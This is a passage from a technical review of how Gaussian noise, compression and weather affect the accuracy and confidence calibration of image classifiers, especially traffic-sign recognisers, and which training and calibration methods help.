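A short distance between two classes means the network treats them as similar. Agarwal and colleagues convert this distance, d, into a vulnerability score, 1 − d/d_max, where d_max is the largest distance between any two classes. They rank all 1,806 possible mix-ups (43 true classes times 42 wrong ones) and label the top quarter "high". The ranking uses only training images, so it is available before any test.

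They repeated the test with three other changes, each at a random strength:

| Change | Strength | Errors in 10,000 | Errors in the "high" quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 388 | 284 (73%) |
| Contrast | Pixel values multiplied by 1 to 3 | 415 | 299 (72%) |
| Blur | Spread of 0.5 to 1.5 pixels | 565 | 425 (75%) |
| Brightness | 0 to 0.4 added to pixel values | 704 | 533 (76%) |
| Gaussian noise | σ of 0.01 to 0.1 | 788 | 564 (72%) |

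If all pairs of classes were equally likely to be confused, the last column would be near 25%. Noise therefore mainly causes more of the mistakes the network already tends to make. It also causes some unusual ones. Errors in the lowest quarter, between the classes the network separates best, rose from 1 to 27.

Noise caused the most errors of the four changes, but that ranking depends on the chosen strengths. The test also provides little evidence about faint noise. If σ was drawn uniformly, only about one image in nine received noise with a σ of 0.02 or less, and stronger noise probably caused most of the extra errors.

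Agarwal and colleagues then added classifiers, trained on other images, to check the sign's shape, colour and class. The combined system gives no answer when the classifiers disagree. On clean images, 65 of the original network's 388 errors went undetected because the additional classifiers agreed with the wrong label. On noisy images, 196 of 788 did. Noise doubled the original network's errors but tripled the undetected ones, so it made the classifiers more likely to be wrong together. About 173 of the 196 undetected errors on noisy images were in the "high" quarter.

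Both groups mainly count labels. Their figures don't show how much confidence the networks lost on the signs they still classified correctly.

### The missing confidence curves

A curve of mean confidence against σ for correctly labelled signs would answer the question directly, but such curves appear to be scarce. In closely related work, *Symbolic Perception Risk in Autonomous Driving* (2023) feeds noisy GTSRB images to a network to simulate how its softmax outputs change as a car approaches a sign.

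Tests on driving images also tend to use noise much stronger than the running example's σ = 0.02. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022), which estimates the rate of rare errors on GTSRB, uses σ = 0.2. *RESBev* (2026), a study of driving perception, sets σ at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 times the image's brightness range. For an image that uses the full range, even the lowest setting is about five times the σ in the running example.

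*KS(conf)* (2018) includes faint noise, but on ordinary photographs. It presents a statistical test that compares the confidence scores in a batch of images with those from normal operation, and raises an alarm if the two distributions differ. The noise ranged from 5 grey levels (σ = 0.02) to 100. At 5 grey levels, the test could not detect the noise from the confidence scores of two of the networks, VGG19 and NASNetAlarge, even with large batches. For NASNetAlarge, noise of 10 grey levels was also almost undetectable. With stronger noise, the usual peak at high confidence began to disappear for all the networks.

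These results are evidence that faint noise doesn't usually cause a large drop in confidence, since a widespread drop would have changed the distribution enough for the test to detect. The test could still miss large drops on a small share of images, and a particular stop sign could be among them. The results also don't carry over directly to small sign crops, which contain less detail and give the networks a different task.

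An older study, *Confidence estimation in Deep Neural networks via density modelling* (2017), found the opposite problem. Softmax confidence on handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs stayed high as the researchers added noise, although they wanted it to fall steadily. Both results come from networks that are at least eight years old. They show that confidence can respond to noise in very different ways, but we can't use them to estimate how much confidence a current sign classifier would lose.

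The best recent numbers on the confidence of sign classifiers come from tests with snow and rain. In *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) used CURE-TSR, a set of real and computer-generated sign images in 14 classes. CURE-TSR also includes noisy images, but they tested only snow and rain, at five strengths, with 3,334 test images each. They used a small network with two convolutional layers and 32 × 32 inputs, and averaged the results over five training runs.

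A version trained only on clean images did well on clean images. In the heaviest rain, its accuracy was 57.9% and its expected calibration error was above 30 percentage points. If all of that error was overconfidence, its average confidence was close to 90% even though more than 40% of its predictions were wrong. In the heaviest snow, its accuracy fell below 70%, and its calibration error was again above 30 points. The most extreme result came from AugMix, a training method that mixes several simple image changes. With AugMix, accuracy in the heaviest rain was 29.7% and the calibration error was 54.6 points.

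The confidence of these networks fell too little. This is a different failure from the stop sign example, where confidence falls from 99% to 65% while the label stays the same. It is unknown whether Gaussian noise would affect these networks in the same way, since rain streaks and snowflakes, unlike Gaussian noise, hide parts of a sign and add new shapes.

The 2026 study with matched noise offers only indirect evidence, because it gives no average confidence under Gaussian noise. It mainly studied NoiseCAM, a method that tries to recognise attacked images by mapping which parts of an image drive the prediction. NoiseCAM was right only about 53% of the time, little better than guessing. Confidence alone separated attacked images from the others better, scoring 0.78 to 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It caught over 90% of the attacks, but raised so many false alarms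 that its overall accuracy was only 57% to 67%. Worst-case attacks therefore seem to disturb confidence on signs much more than they disturb the maps.

### Compression after the noise

Ford and colleagues found that saving a noisy image as a JPEG can lower a classifier's accuracy more than the noise does. They trained an Inception-v3 network on photographs with added Gaussian noise and tested it on ImageNet-C at the strongest noise setting. The network labeled 57% of images correctly when their code added the noise and passed the images straight to it. It labeled only 10% correctly on the public ImageNet-C files, which have the same type and strength of noise but are saved as JPEGs.

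In one example, the network classified the uncompressed noisy picture as "space shuttle" with 99% confidence and the compressed version as "submarine" with 52%. A person can hardly see a difference between the two. A rule that ignores readings below 90% would have stopped the error, but we can't tell from one picture how often that happens.

The loss was much greater for the network trained on noise than for an ordinary one. These are their accuracies under Gaussian noise, averaged over the five strengths:

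| Inception-v3 network | Noise added in memory | Public JPEG files |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 40.3% | 36.6% |
| Trained on noise | 67.5% | 40.3% |

Compression reduced the advantage of noise training from 27 points to 4, probably because the network had learned to cope with independent noise. JPEG compression processes blocks of pixels together, so the errors are no longer independent.

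The accuracies are from 2019 and don't show how well current networks do on ImageNet-C. The effect still matters when testing a sign classifier. Code that adds noise in memory gives the network exactly the noise the tester chose, while images from a car's camera may be compressed first, so a result from one setting may not hold in the other.

### Fog, low sun and blocked signs

How much noise lowers accuracy compared with other distortions varies between tests. In Ford and colleagues' results, the ordinary network's accuracy was 40.3% with either Gaussian noise or defocus blur, and 60.0% with fog. In Agarwal and colleagues' test, noise caused more errors than blur. Neither ranking is general, because there is no common scale for matching an amount of fog to noise with a σ of 0.1.

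Stopping distance offers a more practical scale. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, asked whether a car would recognise a stop sign early enough to brake. The researchers, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, used five detectors, which find and classify objects in a whole street scene: YOLOv8, YOLOv9, two versions of DETR, and RT-DETR. They calculate the stopping distance in metres as

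$$d_{\mathrm{stop}} = \frac{s\,r}{3.6} + \frac{s^2}{250\,f}$$

where s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction between tyres and road. At 30 mph (48 km/h) on dry asphalt, they set the distance at 25.55 m. By then, the average of the five detectors' probabilities for "stop sign" must have reached 0.75, and it must not fall back below that level as the car gets closer.

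This rule is strict because any probability below 0.20 counts as zero. If one detector misses the sign, the other four must average 94%.

The team ran 972 simulated approaches with different combinations of cloud, rain, fog, sun position and obstruction, then 1,056 more under harsher conditions. Many runs passed. Among the weather settings, thick fog and a low sun did the most harm. The researchers describe several failures in detail, including these:

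| Scene | Average probability at 25.55 m | Distance at which it settles above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather, ambulance hiding part of the sign | About 0 | Under 13.55 m |
| Rain at night, same ambulance | About 0 | About 12.55 m |
| Sign with altered colours and texture, clear weather | 0.40 | About 8 m |
| Same altered sign, glare from a low sun | 0.40 | About 8 m |
| Same altered sign, thick fog and a low sun | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

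In the ambulance scenes, the obstruction accounted for nearly all of the delay, and rain at night added only about a metre. For the altered sign, glare made no difference at 25.55 m, but fog removed almost all of the remaining confidence. These cases were hand-picked, so they illustrate how the detectors fail but not how often.

The rule is too lenient for the rainy scenes. The team used the dry-road distance of 25.55 m throughout, although their formula gives 50.7 m for a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.25. A detector could therefore pass at 26 m in the rain, which is too late for a car that needs about twice that distance.

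Similar problems appeared in two drives with a real car, with a person partly blocking the sign. At 10 mph, the average probability passed 0.75 at about 28 m, then dropped from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 m before recovering. At 25 mph, it was zero at the stopping distance of 19 m and reached 0.75 only at about 13 m. All five detectors agreed at 19 m because they all missed the sign, so agreement between detectors is a poor substitute for confidence that the sign is there.

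The study did not include Gaussian noise. Its simulated camera, unlike a real one, produces no motion blur at speed, and its weather effects are simplified. A tester could still apply its method to noise by raising σ until the average probability no longer reaches 0.75 in time, then reporting that σ.

### Vision-language models

Researchers have also begun to test vision-language models, which process both pictures and text, on traffic signs. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces TS-1M, a collection of more than a million sign images in 454 classes, and compares four such models with ordinary classifiers. CLIP, which picks the class whose text description best matches the picture, did well on rare signs and on signs from regions left out of its training.

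The benchmark's test for unclear images consists of signs smaller than 30 × 30 pixels, so it measures the effect of missing detail, not noise. Noise appears only among the altered copies that the team added to the collection. By the team's percentages, images with added blur or noise make up about 5% of the total. The results for some models also cover only the labels. BLIP-2, for example, writes out the sign's name, and the researchers check whether it matches the correct one.

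Other tests cover either driving or Gaussian noise, but not both. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses glare, fog, motion blur and blocked lenses. *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* (2026) uses low light, motion blur and obstruction on street scenes that include traffic signs. *Evaluating Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Noisy Conditions* (2025) adds Gaussian noise, with σ from 0.05 to 0.3, but the task is captioning general images.

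Noe, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) provide the closest figures on how far to trust such a model's reading of a damaged sign image in *Beyond Accuracy*. They showed 30 British signs to four systems built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and covered between none and 90% of each sign. A language model scored each answer's quality from 0 to 10. A separate, stricter check tested only whether the answer meant the same as a human-written reference description.

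With the whole sign visible, 60% of GPT-4o's answers had a quality score above 7, and about one in five of those failed the strict check. With only a tenth of the sign visible, 5% scored above 7, and more than half of those failed. High-scoring answers therefore became both rarer and less likely to be right as the sign disappeared. The strict check sometimes rejected answers that ordinary readers would accept, so not every failure is a misread sign. The quality score came from a separate judge that had the reference answer, which a car on the road would not have, and it does not measure GPT-4o's own confidence.

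## Is a fall in confidence a fault or a correct warning?

A fall in confidence can be either a fault or a correct warning, and the confidence alone doesn't show which. A fall from 99% to 65% is a correct warning if the classifier misreads about a third of the images to which it gives 65%, and a fault if it still reads nearly all of them correctly. Tests on corrupted images more often find the opposite fault, in which accuracy falls but confidence stays too high.

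### How far confidence should fall

An ideal observer is a theoretical classifier that knows exactly how the images of each class vary and makes the best possible use of that knowledge. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose it sees only one number x per image, such as a measurement of the sign's shape, and has to choose between two equally likely classes. In each class, x follows a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, and the two means lie 3τ apart. The best rule is to choose the class with the nearer mean. Its accuracy, and the log-odds of the chosen class (which correspond to the logit margin), are

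$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{2\sqrt{v}}\right), \qquad \text{log-odds at } x = \frac{\Delta\,|x-c|}{v}$$

where Δ is the distance between the means, c is the midpoint and v is the variance of x within a class.

Without noise, the variance v is τ², so the best possible accuracy is Φ(1.5), or 93%. At a class mean, the log-odds are 4.5, which gives a confidence of 98.9%. Gaussian noise with σ = τ doubles the variance to 2τ². The best possible accuracy then drops to Φ(1.06), or 86%, and the log-odds at a class mean halve to 2.25, which gives a confidence of 90.5%. Some loss of confidence is therefore correct. An observer that still reported 98.9% at a class mean would be overconfident, because almost one in ten noisy images with that value of x belongs to the other class.

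With σ = 0.1τ, the best possible accuracy falls from 93.3% to 93.2%, and confidence at a class mean stays near 98.9%. The effect depends on the size of the noise relative to the differences within and between classes. If a person can still read a noisy stop sign easily, the noise has probably removed little of the information that separates it from other signs, so an ideal observer's confidence would stay close to 99%.

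A real classifier can still be right to report 65%. The ideal observer shows how accurately the sign could be read from the image, whereas calibration compares a classifier's confidence with its actual accuracy. If a network reads only 65 of 100 such signs correctly, 65% is the right confidence for it, even if a person would read all 100. The fault is then the network's low accuracy, and its low confidence is a correct warning.

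### Three batches of noisy stop signs

Suppose a system accepts only readings above 80%, and a tester gives it 1,000 noisy stop signs. In these three invented cases, every reading has a confidence close to the batch's mean:

| Batch | Mean confidence | Correct labels | Effect of the 80% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underconfident | 60% | 950 | Loses 950 correct readings to stop 50 wrong ones |
| Calibrated on average | 60% | 600 | Loses 600 correct readings to stop 400 wrong ones |
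| Overconfident | 85% | 600 | Accepts everything, including 400 wrong readings |

On the road, the system can't distinguish the underconfident batch from the calibrated one, because it has the 60% confidence but not the true labels. Only a test on labelled images can distinguish them. The overconfident batch is the most dangerous because the rule does nothing. The underconfident batch reduces availability because the car behaves as if it could barely recognize stop signs, although it misclassifies only one in twenty.

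A real test would also include other signs. Calibration is averaged over all the images a classifier labels, so a classifier can be calibrated overall but underconfident on stop signs and overconfident on a rarer sign.

### What tests on photographs have found

Modern work on this question began with clean images. Guo and colleagues trained LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, and a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet's expected calibration error was 4.9 percentage points. The ResNet was more accurate, but its calibration error was 16.5 points, and its average confidence was well above its accuracy. On most of the other data sets they tried, calibration error was between 4 and 10 points.

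The researchers then varied one design choice at a time. Deeper networks, wider networks, batch normalisation and a weaker penalty on large weights were all associated with worse calibration, though the researchers did not claim that these choices caused it. They explain the pattern by the training loss, which penalises a low probability for the right class. Once a network classifies almost every training image correctly, it can reduce the loss further only by becoming more confident. In one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on the same images rose, so the network's labels improved as its probabilities got worse.

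One of their exceptions was a network that classified photographs of house numbers with an error rate of about 2% and a calibration error of only 0.4 points. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so a classifier that is right on 99% of clean GTSRB images can likewise be overconfident by at most 1 point on average. Good calibration on clean signs is therefore almost automatic and is little evidence of good calibration on noisy ones.

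Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) measured calibration on corrupted images in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, using a 20-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one for ImageNet. They applied 16 types of corruption at five strengths each. For ordinarily trained networks, the median calibration error over the corrupted versions was 12.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 10.2 points on ImageNet. In the worst quarter, it was above 28.8 and 16.4 points. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the corruption grew stronger. Recalibrating on clean images by temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one fitted number, helped less as the corruption grew stronger, and the error in the worst quarter on CIFAR-10 was still above 18 points.

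Those networks are old, and newer designs do better. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) compared 180 networks from 16 families in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. On ImageNet-C, calibration worsened more slowly for vision transformers and MLP-Mixers than for the other families. Neither uses convolution, the older networks' method of sliding small filters across the image. Larger networks tended to be slightly worse calibrated on clean images but better calibrated on heavily corrupted ones. In the three best families, calibration error changed much less than the error rate did, so the loss of accuracy was the bigger problem.

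Ovadia's group (2019) found that calibration on clean images usually doesn't predict calibration under corruption, while Minderer's (2021) found that the networks best calibrated on clean images were also the best calibrated on several kinds of shifted images. These results seem to disagree, but the 2019 study mostly held the network fixed and changed the method for estimating confidence, while the 2021 study changed the network. A tester who improves a sign classifier's clean calibration by adjusting its outputs is also keeping the network fixed, and shouldn't expect the improvement to hold under noise.

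Clean tests are also an unreliable guide to lost accuracy. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, trained many versions of three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and checked which measurements on clean data, including calibration error, predicted how much accuracy would fall on corrupted images. Measurements that worked for clean test images did not reliably work for corrupted ones.

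*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that recent networks often lean towards underconfidence, rather than overconfidence, on clean images. Of the networks it tested, BEiT, a vision transformer, lost the least accuracy and calibration under corruption. One network's confidence rose under distribution shift, which partly offset its initial underconfidence. A falling calibration error can therefore be misleading. Suppose a network averages 80% confidence and 90% accuracy on clean images. If noise lowers its accuracy to 80% and leaves its confidence unchanged, its average confidence matches its accuracy, but its error rate doubles from 10% to 20%.

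There is less evidence on models that answer questions about pictures, and it is older. *Know What You do not Know* (2025) examined the confidence that three models, including OpenAI's early vision model GPT-4V, stated in their answers about corrupted images. Where there were enough answers to judge, the models were overconfident. GPT-4V did best and came close to calibration on blurred images.

#### How the measurement can mislead

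Expected calibration error is biased upward, and the bias is larger for noisy images. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier usually won't get exactly 60% right in a small group of predictions made at 60% confidence, and every chance deviation adds to the measured error. With 30 predictions in a group, the average deviation is about 7 points at 60% accuracy but only 1.5 points at 99%, so noise that lowers accuracy from 99% to 60% would raise the measured error by more than 5 points even if calibration stayed perfect.

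Minderer and colleagues found this bias strong enough that more accurate networks appeared better or worse calibrated depending on the number of groups. GTSRB is prone to the same problem because its test images show few different physical signs. Each of 15 equal groups would contain 842 images but only about 28 signs. If all the images of one sign tend to be right or wrong together, each group's measured accuracy is closer in precision to an estimate from 28 predictions than to one from 842.

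### Why confidence usually lags behind accuracy

Return to the two classes, and suppose the classifier applies its clean-image rule to noisy images because nothing has told it about the noise. Let z be the true class's logit minus its rival's, so that the label is wrong when z is negative. Across many images, let z be normal with mean m̄ and standard deviation s, where s now includes the differences between images as well as the effect of noise. If the classifier treats the two classes symmetrically, a logit difference z in favour of one class is evidence for it with log-odds of

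$$\ln\frac{\exp\!\left(-(z-\bar m)^2/2s^2\right)}{\exp\!\left(-(z+\bar m)^2/2s^2\right)} = \frac{2\bar m}{s^2}\,z$$

The softmax function, however, treats z itself as the log-odds. It is right only when s² = 2m̄. If s² is larger, the classifier is overconfident, and if s² is smaller, it is underconfident. Starting from the ideal observer's clean images, noise could do any of these things:

| Effect on z | Mean m̄ | Spread s | s²/2m̄ | Accuracy | Mean confidence |
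|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Spreads it out | 4.5 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 85.6% | 92.6% |
| Lowers it by 2 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 79.8% | 87.6% |
| Halves it | 2.25 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 93.3% | 85.7% |

In the row where noise spreads out the logit differences, accuracy falls by almost 8 points and mean confidence by less than 1 point. Noise pushes some images far onto the wrong side of the boundary, and the classifier is as confident about them as about images equally far on the correct side. A downward drift also lowers accuracy more than confidence. Both effects appeared in the earlier stop-sign example with drift, at σ = 0.03.

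Confidence falls for no good reason when noise shrinks the differences between logits without changing their order, because the predicted labels stay the same. A loss of contrast inside the network could have this effect, as could a rise in the scores of many unlikely classes.

Faint noise can cause mild underconfidence even without shrinking. In the earlier stop-sign example without drift, mean confidence at σ = 0.02 is 96%, although the label is right in 99% of noisy copies. At σ = 0.05, mean confidence is 93%, but the label is right in only 82% of copies. Mean confidence and accuracy are equal near σ = 0.03. A tester may therefore find underconfidence or overconfidence depending on the noise level, and tests at the strengths used in ImageNet-C would miss the underconfidence at σ = 0.02.

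The table assumes two symmetrical classes and normal distributions, so a real classifier with 43 classes will not follow it exactly. The direction of the effect is consistent with what Ovadia's group measured and with the poor calibration of the sign classifiers in heavy rain.

### When confidence no longer picks out the errors

Two classifiers can both average 60% confidence and get 600 of 1,000 readings right, yet differ in how well their confidence separates correct readings from wrong ones. The AUROC measures this separation as the chance that a randomly chosen correct reading has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It ranges from 0.5, when confidence is no better than chance at telling them apart, to 1, when every correct reading has higher confidence than every wrong one.

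| How the 1,000 readings divide | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score | Readings above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 60%, 600 correct | 0 points | 0.50 | 0.24 | None |
| 500 at 95% (475 correct), 500 at 25% (125 correct) | 0 points | 0.86 | 0.12 | 475 correct, 25 wrong |
| 500 at 95% (300 correct), 500 at 25% (300 correct) | 35 points | 0.50 | 0.36 | 300 correct, 200 wrong |

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a correct reading as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Ovadia and colleagues use a version of it because it splits into parts. For groups of readings with equal confidence,

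$$\text{Brier} = \sum_m w_m(\mathrm{conf}_m-\mathrm{acc}_m)^2 \;-\; \sum_m w_m(\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{acc})^2 \;+\; \mathrm{acc}(1-\mathrm{acc})$$

where w_m is the group's share of the readings and acc without a subscript is the overall accuracy. The leading sum is miscalibration. The sum after it measures how well the confidence sorts the readings into reliable and unreliable groups, and it lowers the score. All three classifiers in the table have the same last term, 0.24, so the whole difference comes from the two sums.

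Poor calibration is easier to fix when correct readings still get higher confidence than wrong ones. In the underconfident batch of stop signs, suppose the 950 correct readings have a confidence of 62% and the 50 wrong ones 22%, which still averages 60%. The 80% rule rejects everything, but a 50% rule would accept every correct reading and no wrong one. A tester could also keep the 80% rule and rescale the confidences so that only the correct readings pass it.

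Rescaling confidence scores can't correct their ranking, because it moves right and wrong readings together. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) gives this as the reason temperature scaling failed in its tests on degraded images: the method redistributes probability but can't add information about which answers are wrong. Progress on one measure also may not carry over to another. The calibration method *TrustMix* (2026) was tested at the highest corruption strength with networks that included a vision transformer. It had the lowest or joint-lowest calibration error on every data set, but other methods sometimes beat it on logarithmic loss, which also rewards separating right answers from wrong ones.

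*CRS-Bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a medical imaging study, is the broadest recent comparison of the two losses. It tested 15 pretrained image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of features, with a simple classifier on top. The images were skin photographs, eye photographs and chest X-rays, degraded with blur, compression, lower contrast, cropping and noise. Over 43 combinations of encoder and data set, the loss of AUROC and the rise in calibration error had a correlation of 0.63, so each accounts for about 40% (0.63 squared) of the variation in the other.

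The encoders MedGemma and MedSigLIP still distinguished diseases well in degraded skin photographs, but their calibration error rose by 11.3 and 9.4 points, respectively. LLaVA-Med's calibration error on eye photographs rose by 12.8 points on average and 41.8 at worst. On chest X-rays, no encoder's calibration error rose by more than 3.8 points.

This is only indirect evidence about whether a traffic sign classifier gives its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. The AUROC in Lin and colleagues' study measures how often images with a disease score above images without it. A classifier could get worse at separating classes and still give its mistakes some of its lowest confidence scores. The noise in the study was also Rician, a type found in magnetic resonance scans, and was only one of the five changes included in the correlation.

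#### Noticing noise is a different task

An uncertainty score can respond strongly to noise and still be poor at identifying which predictions are wrong. *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin, 2025) compares two systems, each made of three networks, on 2,000 images of handwritten digits with added Gaussian noise (σ = 0.2, clipped to the valid range). CDEC, the paper's own method, uses networks that estimate how much evidence supports each class. CBDL averages over many plausible settings of the network weights. Neither system was trained on noisy images.

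| System | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noisy | AUROC for telling noisy images from clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDEC | 98.1% | 47.9% | 0.934 |
| CBDL | 97.5% | 90.3% | 0.788 |

CDEC detected the noise much better than CBDL but classified the noisy digits much less accurately. Its warning was correct, since it misclassified more than half of them. CBDL's weaker response is not a fault in itself, because it still classified nine out of ten correctly. Rejecting every noisy image would prevent 52 errors per 100 images with CDEC, but would also discard 48 correct classifications. With CBDL, it would prevent 10 errors and discard 90 correct classifications.

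The scores in this test measure disagreement within each system's set of predictions, not softmax confidence, and the noise was ten times as strong as in the stop-sign example. Caprio and colleagues point out that separating noisy images from clean ones is a different task from ranking the errors among the noisy images. They did test error ranking on clean digits, where CDEC scored 0.947 and CBDL 0.868.

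### What one dramatic example can prove

A demonstration often uses a single image. For example, a classifier might identify a stop sign with 99% confidence, but with only 65% after faint noise is added, and a person looking at the two versions can't see why. This proves that the classifier is sensitive to that noise on that image. It also refutes any claim that confidence never falls by more than, say, 10 points at that noise level, since one counterexample is enough.

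A single sign that keeps its correct label at 65% confidence can't show that the confidence is wrong, because a calibrated classifier is right 65% of the time at that level. If confidence fell to 65% on seven different signs and all seven kept the correct label, that would be stronger evidence that 65% is too low, because a calibrated classifier would get all seven right only about 5% of the time. With ten signs, the figure is 1.3%.

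This calculation requires a fair sample, and dramatic examples rarely come from one. In the running example without drift, confidence in "stop" falls to 65% or below in about 2% of noise draws. Someone who tries 1,000 draws can therefore expect about 20 results that low, and may show only the worst.

To find out whether a fall in confidence is a fault, a tester needs to count how many labels are correct at each level of confidence, using many different signs chosen before seeing the results. Testing one sign with many draws of noise can mislead. Suppose a classifier gives each of 100 signs 65% confidence in every draw, always reading 65 of them correctly and always misreading the other 35. Its accuracy on any single sign is either 100% or 0%, so it looks badly miscalibrated, but over all 100 signs it is perfectly calibrated.

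## Which training and calibration methods keep confidence reliable under noise?

Some methods help a classifier label noisy images correctly, and others make its confidence match its accuracy, but few do both. Training on noisy images improves accuracy under noise the most. Rescaling the confidence after training takes almost no compute and never changes a label, but a rescaling fitted on clean images often fails on noisy ones.

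### Training on noisy images

The developer adds fresh Gaussian noise to an image each time it comes up in training and keeps the correct label. Ford and colleagues drew σ at random between 0 and an upper limit, so training also included nearly clean images.

Training lowers a loss, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. For the stop sign with a margin of 4.6, the loss is 0.01. If noise spreads the margin with a standard deviation of 2, the average loss rises to about 0.05, because the few draws with a very low margin have a high loss. Halving the gradient length at the same margin would halve the spread, and the average loss would be 0.016. Training on noise therefore favours shorter gradients and larger margins, which make both the label and the confidence less likely to change under noise.

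Training on noise with σ up to 0.4 raised the accuracy of Ford and colleagues' ImageNet network from 40.3% to 67.5% under Gaussian noise added in memory. But accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.2% on clean images, from 60.0% to 54.0% in fog, and from 45.2% to 39.0% at reduced contrast. The drops in fog and at reduced contrast may occur because a network trained on noise relies more on coarse patterns, which these conditions disturb.

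Noise training doesn't make noise harmless, even when the test noise has exactly the strength used in training. Ford and colleagues trained and tested CIFAR-10 networks at matching noise levels:

| σ in training and testing | Accuracy, noisy training images | Accuracy, noisy test images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 100% | 94.8% |
| 0.075 | 100% | 90.4% |
| 0.15 | 99.9% | 77.5% |
| 0.25 | 99.4% | 62.2% |

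The gap at σ = 0.15 is also a reason to distrust the network's confidence, because training keeps raising that confidence even after the network gets nearly every training image right. Ford and colleagues measured accuracy but not calibration, so the size of any overconfidence is unknown.

Training may need only a small share of noisy images. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026), adding strong noise (σ = 0.5) to 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images sharply lowered the loss on noisy test images, and raising the share above 10% helped little further. The main drawback is extra training, and the finished network runs no slower. Developers who store noisy copies of training images also have to keep them out of the test set. Zhao and colleagues kept each original sign image and all its altered copies on the same side of the split, since otherwise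 a test image could be a near-duplicate of a training image.

### Mixed augmentation and large pretrained networks

AugMix is designed for a wider range of conditions than noise alone. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026) adds Gaussian noise to AugMix. This slightly reduced the average error on corrupted images, from 62.4% to 60.8%, and the error on clean images, from 17.8% to 17.5%.

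Mixup blends two training images and their labels. A blend of 70% stop sign and 30% yield sign has the target probabilities 70% and 30%, which discourages extreme confidence. Too much blending can make the classifier underconfident. *Balancing Two Classifiers via A Simplex ETF Structure for Model Calibration* (2025) describes this effect, which depends on the mixing ratio.

Starting from a large pretrained network can help more than either recipe. Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, tested 1,174 pretrained networks on ImageNet with and without Gaussian noise. The noise lowered a large vision transformer's accuracy from 85.8% to 76.6%, and that of a tiny one with similar pretraining from 75.5% to 40.3%. Feeding the tiny network larger images (384 pixels wide instead of 224) raised its accuracy on clean images to 78.4% but lowered its accuracy under noise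 to 30.5%.

Kim and colleagues also recommend larger patches, the squares into which a transformer cuts the image. They prove that doubling the patch width quarters the noise energy after the first layer, if that layer mostly averages nearby pixels. Their ranking makes the benefit look bigger than it is. One network with 32-pixel patches climbed 506 places when they added noise, but it was still less accurate in noise than the 16-pixel version (58.4% against 62.2%), and noise lowered the accuracy of both by almost the same number of points. Their evidence for average pooling is stronger, because they retrained the same network with only the pooling changed. Max pooling keeps the largest value in each small window. Replacing it with averaging raised accuracy in noise from 27.3% to 43.1% on aircraft photographs, but by less than a point on bird photographs.

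*DINOv3* (2025) reports that its network was the most accurate on ImageNet-C of the strong image encoders it compares. But high accuracy doesn't guarantee well-calibrated confidence. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, ConvNeXt was more accurate than an older vision transformer on clean ImageNet photographs (86.2% versus 81.8%) but had a larger calibration error (9.4 versus 3.8 percentage points).

### Re-estimating normalisation statistics

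A developer can correct the activation shifts described earlier by updating the stored batch-normalisation statistics from the incoming images, which needs no labels. If μ and v are a channel's stored mean and variance, and z stands for its activations in a new batch, the update is

$$\Delta = \eta\,(\bar z-\mu), \qquad \mu' = \mu+\Delta, \qquad v' = v+\eta\left(\overline{(z-\mu)^2}-v\right)-\Delta^2$$

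where a bar means the average over the batch and η sets the speed. With η = 1, the new batch replaces the old statistics completely. With η = 0.1, each batch removes a tenth of the remaining error, so correcting 90% of a shift takes 22 batches.

In the earlier ImageNet-C test, this correction raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 11.5 points. It works less well in a car, where only one or two signs may be in view. Averages over so few images vary by chance, and the normalisation layer passes that variation on to every activation. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) tested Tent, a method that also tunes the normalisation layers to make predictions more certain. In networks with batch normalisation, Tent's performance fell severely when batches had fewer than 8 images. Tent was much more stable in networks with group or layer normalisation, which compute their statistics within each image.

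Batches dominated by one class are a separate problem. As a car approaches a stop sign, its camera may supply 30 crops of only that sign. Suppose one channel outputs 2 for stop signs and 0 for other signs, with a stored mean near 0. In a batch of stop signs, the new mean is 2, so the layer subtracts the evidence that identifies the sign. *pFedBBN* (2025) keeps separate statistics for each class and weights the classes equally when averaging them. It must use predicted labels, so misread signs enter the wrong class's statistics.

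The measured gains are mostly in accuracy. Tent trains the classifier to be more certain whether or not its predicted label is right, so Tent's accuracy gains aren't evidence of better calibration.

### Denoising first

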